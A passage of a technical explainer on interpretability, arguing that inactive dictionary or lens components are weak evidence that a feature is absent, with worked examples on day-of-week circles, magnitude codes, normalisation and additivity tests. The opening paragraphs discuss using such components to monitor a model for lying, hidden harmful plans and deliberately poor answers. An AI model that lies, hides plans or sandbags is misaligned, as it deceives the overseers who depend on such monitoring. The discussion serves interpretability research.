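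The strength of a component's silence as evidence that the model isn't lying therefore depends mainly on the share of lies on which the component fires, which Templeton and colleagues found hard to measure. Checking more statements doesn't solve the problem, because a component that represents stories about betrayal rather than the model's own lies could be silent on a thousand lies in a row.

A component can be inactive even when its feature is present. A more specific latent may have absorbed the feature, the dictionary may have no component for it, or the model may represent it at another layer or token. Which features can be detected also depends on the type of dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues found that, even in the best layer, only about 15% of SAE latents aligned closely with a few lens components, excluding latents that mainly predict the next word. Most of what an SAE can detect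 is therefore hard to detect with the lens.

The lens can miss properties that are present, such as the tense of a story, and it can also show a property that the model is only imagining. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was written in Python, "Python" rose in the lens. They also used a probe for real Python code, after removing the part of the probe that the lens could read, and its output hardly changed.

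Gurnee and colleagues point out that the lens might miss some harmful plans, because a model can carry out well-practised tasks without the lens components. A harmful behaviour that training had reinforced often enough might work the same way.

An inactive component is even less informative about capabilities, because a model need not represent a skill it isn't using. A component for designing pathogens should be inactive while the model writes a recipe, even if the model can design a pathogen. The reading matters only on inputs that call for the skill, and on those inputs the analyst can also examine the answer. A model might deliberately give a poor answer, and an active component could then reveal knowledge missing from the answer. An inactive component could still mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the analyst is reading the wrong component.

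## What happens when features are not directions that add?

A component can also stay inactive because the network doesn't represent the feature in the form that the dictionary expects. The equation h = Dz + r, together with the sparse methods for finding z, depends on five assumptions:

- Each feature has one direction, which is the same on every input.
- The contributions of different features sum, so adding one feature leaves the others unchanged.
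- The length of a contribution measures the strength of its feature.
- Few features are active at once.
- Features occur roughly independently of one another.

These can fail separately. For example, a feature that needs a whole plane may still add to other features in the ordinary way.

### Days of the week on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension. They count a feature as irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They require this because a plane of activations may hold two simpler features. For example, a place's latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and two breeds of dog could each have a direction but never occur together.

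To find candidates for features that are not single directions, they grouped the components of SAEs by cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. With one group in GPT-2, the reconstructed activations for the seven days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. Two components are enough to span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on most inputs. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many components that each cover part of the circle.

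Mistral 7B also seems to use its circle. It answered 31 of 49 questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 had a similar circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions, so having the circle was not enough to do the task.

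Few other groups were as clear as the three circles in GPT-2, which ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring groups are features they failed to interpret or whether such features are rare.

### A circle covered by eight components

Suppose a feature takes values around a circle, so that h = (cos θ, sin θ) when it is present and h = 0 when it is absent. The dictionary has eight components of length one, spaced 45° apart, starting at 0°. When the feature is present, the lasso with a very small penalty selects the two components on either side of h, or a single component if h lies exactly on it.

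| θ | Component at 0° | Component at 45° | Component at 90° | Sum of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15° | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0 | 1.07 |
| 22.5° | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 45° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 67.5° | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As the point moves round the circle, the components become active in turn, each with a non-zero coefficient on only a quarter of the circle. With a threshold of 0.5, each component detects the feature at only 13.5% of positions. No single coefficient detects the feature around the whole circle, although every reconstruction is perfect.

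A linear probe also has trouble here, because any reading vector gives negative values on half the circle, so a threshold above zero misses at least half the cases. The feature is therefore not linearly accessible, even though nothing else is active. The sum of the eight coefficients does detect the feature, because it is between 1 and 1.08 when the feature is present and zero when it is absent.

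Circles in real models may be easier to detect. Engels and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each group measured intensity, which made the shape a cone. If we add a third coordinate for intensity, so that h = (cos θ, sin θ, 1), the difference of means over the whole circle is (0, 0, 1). This component detects every position equally well but doesn't distinguish between them. A single vector may be enough to detect that a text mentions a day, but not to identify which day.

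### A ring or seven separate states?

Even the days of the week may not form a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two days represent anything in a model. They moved the activation in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect on later layers. Each step had a small effect near a day and a large effect between days, as if the model were switching between seven states. Moving the activation in a late layer gave a smoother response, but late activations translate almost directly into output scores.

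Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift but found it was small. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours, so the model evidently represents the time of day elsewhere.

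Their evidence from sensitivity is weaker than their evidence from time of day. The output scores of the day names accounted for much of the sevenfold pattern, and nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

If the days of the week are seven states, a dictionary with one component for each day describes them well, but it could fail when two days are present. Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle are about 51° apart, so one unit of Monday plus one unit of Wednesday equals about 1.25 units of Tuesday. A sparse fit would report only Tuesday, even though the text mentioned only Monday and Wednesday.

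Gupta and colleagues gave a model sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. The contributions of the two days clearly did not sum. When a sentence gave both days equal weight, the activation stayed near the direction of one of them but moved 21–27% closer to the centre. A dictionary would report that day with a reduced coefficient, which reflects the uncertainty, and would probably miss the other day.

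### How sparse autoencoders cover curved features

Colours, ages and temperatures vary continuously, so they may fit the picture of a curved surface better than days do. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked at how SAEs represent such surfaces, which they call manifolds. They describe three possibilities:

- In capture, a small fixed group of components spans the whole surface and is active at every point on it.
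- In shattering, each component covers its own region, with little overlap.
- In dilution, many partly redundant components overlap, and no small group accounts for the surface.

They prove that an ideal sparse solver achieves capture if the dictionary contains k components that span the surface and its coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). The guarantee of unique codes requires the same coherence bound, and a single pair of near-duplicate components violates it. If coefficients must be non-negative, two components reach only the wedge between them, so covering a circle in a plane takes at least three.

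Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None achieved capture. They needed many more components than a surface had dimensions to reconstruct it well, which is dilution. Individual components worked as local detectors, with coefficients that rose and fell smoothly along the surface. On the surface for calendar years, some components responded to a particular decade. Others responded to a particular last digit and so became active every ten years. A detector for 1987 built on a last-digit component would also respond to 1977.

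Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, since many different sets of components cover the same surface equally well. The circle example doesn't support this explanation, because however we rotate its eight components, each old one is within 22.5° of a new one, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Paulo and Belrose would have counted these as shared, because their threshold was 0.7. The explanation is more plausible for surfaces with more dimensions or fewer components.

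### When magnitude says which position, not how much

A network can also use the length of a contribution to store something other than strength. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. These networks read their input one symbol at a time and keep a single state vector, so that vector has to hold the whole sequence.

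The smallest networks gave each symbol one direction and used its magnitude to encode the position. In a simplified version with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the state for the sequence a, b, a is

h = a + 0.1b + 0.01a = 1.01a + 0.1b

A dictionary with components for a and b gives the correct amounts, 1.01 and 0.1. But with a threshold of 0.5, b would count as absent, although it is the second symbol. Adding components for "a in first place" and "a in third place" wouldn't help, because the two would be the same vector up to scale.

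Removing one layer at a time still recovers the sequence. The largest coefficient belongs to a, so the first symbol is a. Subtracting exactly one unit of a leaves 0.01a + 0.1b, so the second symbol is b. Subtracting 0.1b then leaves 0.01a, so the third symbol is a. Matching pursuit would subtract all 1.01 units of a in its first step and lose the third symbol, so decoding requires knowing the scales.

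Csordás and colleagues tested which form each network used by editing the state to change particular symbols and checking whether the network then produced the new sequence. The table shows how often the edits worked when they assumed a separate subspace for each position, a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols, or a magnitude for each position.

| Numbers in the state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Magnitude per position |
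|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The larger networks had linear representations, so a shortage of space probably caused the magnitude code. The last column is also high for the larger networks, which suggests that a successful magnitude edit doesn't prove that a network relies on magnitudes.

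On the networks with 64 numbers, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer both failed to decode the sequence. Only probes that removed the symbols one by one succeeded. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't test this. The code suits a task in which the network needs the symbols in order, but it would be a poor way to store features that a network has to look up in any order.

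### Normalisation makes features compete

A more common reason why length may not measure strength is that most transformers have a normalisation layer that rescales the activation to a roughly constant size before it enters each attention or MLP layer.

Suppose an activation is w + u, where u is the feature of interest, w is everything else, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. After the activation is rescaled to length one, the coefficient of u is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If another feature in the text adds 3v, where v is a unit vector orthogonal to both, the length before rescaling becomes √11 and the rescaled coefficient of u falls to about 0.30. The network added the same amount of u both times, but a threshold of 0.5 on the rescaled coefficient detects it only in the first case.

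An analyst can avoid this error by reading the activation before the normalisation layer, or by multiplying the coefficients by the activation's original length. Each coefficient then measures how much of the feature the activation contains, but not how strongly the feature affects the next layer, which receives the rescaled activation. This is one more reason why a feature with a large coefficient can have a small effect on the output.

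### Many weak contributions at once

A sparse code omits information that the network spreads thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple model of this problem, in which a language model's activation during reasoning contains a fixed amount of one stable direction plus random variation over many other directions. The stable direction might correspond to a typical turn of phrase.

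Suppose the stable direction has a coefficient of 1, and a hundred other orthogonal directions have random coefficients with a typical size of 0.1. The stable direction and the hundred others combined then have the same average squared length. The lasso with λ = 0.6 moves every coefficient 0.3 closer to zero, stopping at zero, so the stable direction keeps a coefficient of 0.7 and only about three in a thousand of the others stay nonzero. A top-k encoder with k = 10 keeps the stable direction and the nine largest others. Those nine hold about 40% of the hundred directions' combined squared length, but which nine are kept changes from input to input.

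The resulting detector would respond to the turn of phrase and miss most of the variation between pieces of reasoning. A linear probe has an advantage because it can give each of the hundred directions a small weight.

This is a theoretical model, and it is unclear how much of a real activation has this form. The large residuals in Wang and Reid's measurements could come from many weak contributions, but they could also come from a dictionary that lacks the right components.

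### Features that occur together

The lasso's penalty implicitly treats features as independent. If the noise is normally distributed and codes have a prior probability proportional to exp(−λΣ|z_j|), minimising the squared error plus λΣ|z_j| gives the most probable code. This prior is a product with one factor for each feature, so under it the presence of one feature does not change the probability of the others.

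This matters when two codes fit equally well, as in the example with three components. If d₁ and d₂ usually occurred together and d₁ and d₃ never did, the code with d₁ and d₂ would be more sensible, but the lasso would still select d₁ and d₃. When the dictionary is learned as well, dependent features also cause absorption and vectors that mix concepts, such as those for neckties and beards.

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* examines a different kind of independence, between neighbouring patches of an image. An SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches would leave its training objective unchanged. But objects extend over several patches. In the image model DINOv2, a patch's true neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. SAE components for objects were often inactive on part of the object.

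The paper's alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the code into a smooth part that neighbouring patches share and a local part. For each class in a set of labelled scenes, the researchers measured detection by dividing the best component's F1 score by a linear probe's. Spatial-SAE raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4% for top-k SAEs, which still leaves the best component far behind the probe. Reconstruction got worse, especially for fine detail. Holes probably matter less when the question is whether an object appears anywhere in the image, because they may not change the maximum over all patches. Spatial-SAE doesn't address dependence between different features in the same patch, so it is unlikely to prevent absorption.

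### Testing whether contributions add

An analyst can test additivity with four versions of an input: one with neither of two features, one with each feature alone, and one with both. If the contributions sum, then

h_both − h_A − h_B + h_neither = 0

In the normalisation example with one unit of u and one of v, this combination is zero before rescaling and about (−0.13, −0.13, 0.16) in the directions u, v and w afterwards. Adding v lowers the rescaled coefficient of u from 0.71 to 0.58.

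It is better to apply this test to the activations before looking at the coefficients, because a coefficient can change when another feature appears even if the activations add perfectly. Interference, absorption or a poor solver can cause this. A non-zero result also doesn't always rule out a dictionary. The network may have a separate feature for the combination, like the components for blue squares in the earlier example, and one extra column in the dictionary could represent it.

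Gupta and colleagues ran a version of this test on natural text. They took 16-token web excerpts that ended in a day of the week and replaced the day with each of the other six. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. Subtracting the average over each excerpt's seven versions reduced the typical distance to 0.23 radii.

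About seven eighths of the squared scatter came from shifts that each context applied equally to all seven days, as additivity predicts. The remaining eighth depended on the combination of context and day. Contexts also made the whole arrangement of days larger or smaller, which rescaling could explain but a sum of fixed vectors can't. This is good evidence that addition is a reasonable approximation here, although the evidence covers only one feature in a two-dimensional plane.

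The context shifts the activation, much as background noise alters the signal in sound detection. A detector whose dictionary contains only the seven days would fit this shift as part of the day and could often return the wrong day.

The residual provides another test. If the dictionary is complete and contributions add, the residual should be noise that nobody can predict from the features. The analyst can train a classifier to detect a feature, or a pair of features, from the residual alone. Success has several possible causes, though:

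- The lasso's shrinkage leaves part of every active component in the residual, unless the analyst refits the coefficients by least squares.
- If the dictionary lacks a component, adding one in the main direction of the residual should remove the structure.
- If the feature lies on a curved surface, each added component should remove only part of the structure.
- If two features interact, the structure should appear only when both are present.

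Any such test should first succeed on data with a known answer. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) builds an artificial language for this purpose, with 60 word forms, four classes and 400 contexts. The form, the class and the context each affect the next token separately, and the combination of form and class has a further effect. The researchers control the strength of all these effects and the complexity of the combined form and class effect, so they know how far the language is from being purely additive.

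### Reading a group instead of one component

A dictionary can represent a feature that needs a plane by grouping components into blocks. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes one such method, in which each block has a few orthogonal components of length one and the encoder selects the blocks with the longest coefficient vectors. In the circle example, a block that matches the plane has the coefficient vector (cos θ, sin θ). Its length is always 1, so one threshold detects the feature at every angle, and the angle gives the feature's value.

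Larger blocks also pick up more interference. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a reading of 1/64 on a single component and a length of about 1/16 across a block of 16 components. A length can't be negative, so interference always raises the reading. The threshold therefore has to be higher for a larger block.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a similar design and proves that one block can hold an entire multi-dimensional feature. It also proves that training with unlimited data recovers the feature's subspace. These proofs cover the activations of a single feature, so they don't establish how well the method separates many overlapping ones. The concept cones of Li and colleagues have been tested more directly on real data, but on image retrieval rather than detection.

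Another option is to keep an ordinary SAE and group its components afterwards. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping components with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail, because components that together span a surface may be nearly orthogonal, and those that cover neighbouring parts of it need not have similar directions. They instead record which components are active on each input and fit an Ising model to these records. This statistical model estimates how strongly each pair of components tends to occur together or exclude each other, allowing for how often each is active overall.

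Bhalla and colleagues compared the methods on colours, days and temperatures, using the three best components for each. The Ising model and a simpler measure of how often one component is active when another is both separated the three groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. The test was small, with only nine components, and they describe the approach as an unreliable workaround until better dictionaries exist.

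Detecting a known feature is easier, because labelled examples can identify the group of components. K-sparse probing with a larger k does this if the examples cover the whole surface. A probe trained only on texts about Monday and Tuesday is unlikely to include the component for Saturday.

The main proposal for nested features, such as "animal" and "dog", is an encoder with several steps, like the matching pursuit SAE. Costa and colleagues cite a 2007 result that matching pursuit can recover the right components even when some overlap heavily, as long as the heavy overlaps stay within small groups. Nested concepts might well overlap in this way. However, the clearest evidence of a hierarchy in their SAE comes from handwritten digits, and matching pursuit SAEs did worse than ordinary ones at sparse probing on language models.

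### Is local linearity enough?

One reply to the evidence about curved features is that a detector doesn't have to cover the whole surface. A small enough piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat, so a single component can detect the values in that piece. For example, someone who wants to detect red may not care that colours form a continuous surface.

Bhalla and colleagues' results support the geometric part of this argument. Their SAEs reconstructed surfaces from local, nearly flat pieces, and most components responded to a limited range of values. But they did not measure how often a detector built from those components misses the feature.

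Detecting the entire feature requires components for every piece, and the number needed grows quickly with the feature's dimensions. In the circle example, the largest of the eight coefficients never falls below 0.54, so thresholding it at 0.5 finds every case. With the same spacing, a surface with two such coordinates needs about 64 components, and one with three needs about 512. If the analyst overlooks some components, the detector will miss the same values every time, and testing won't reveal this if the test set lacks those values.

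Local linearity also doesn't help detect magnitude codes. In the small recurrent networks, two symbols in different positions share one direction, so dividing the space into smaller regions of direction would not separate them. A detector for such a code needs the scale of each position and must remove the larger contributions first.
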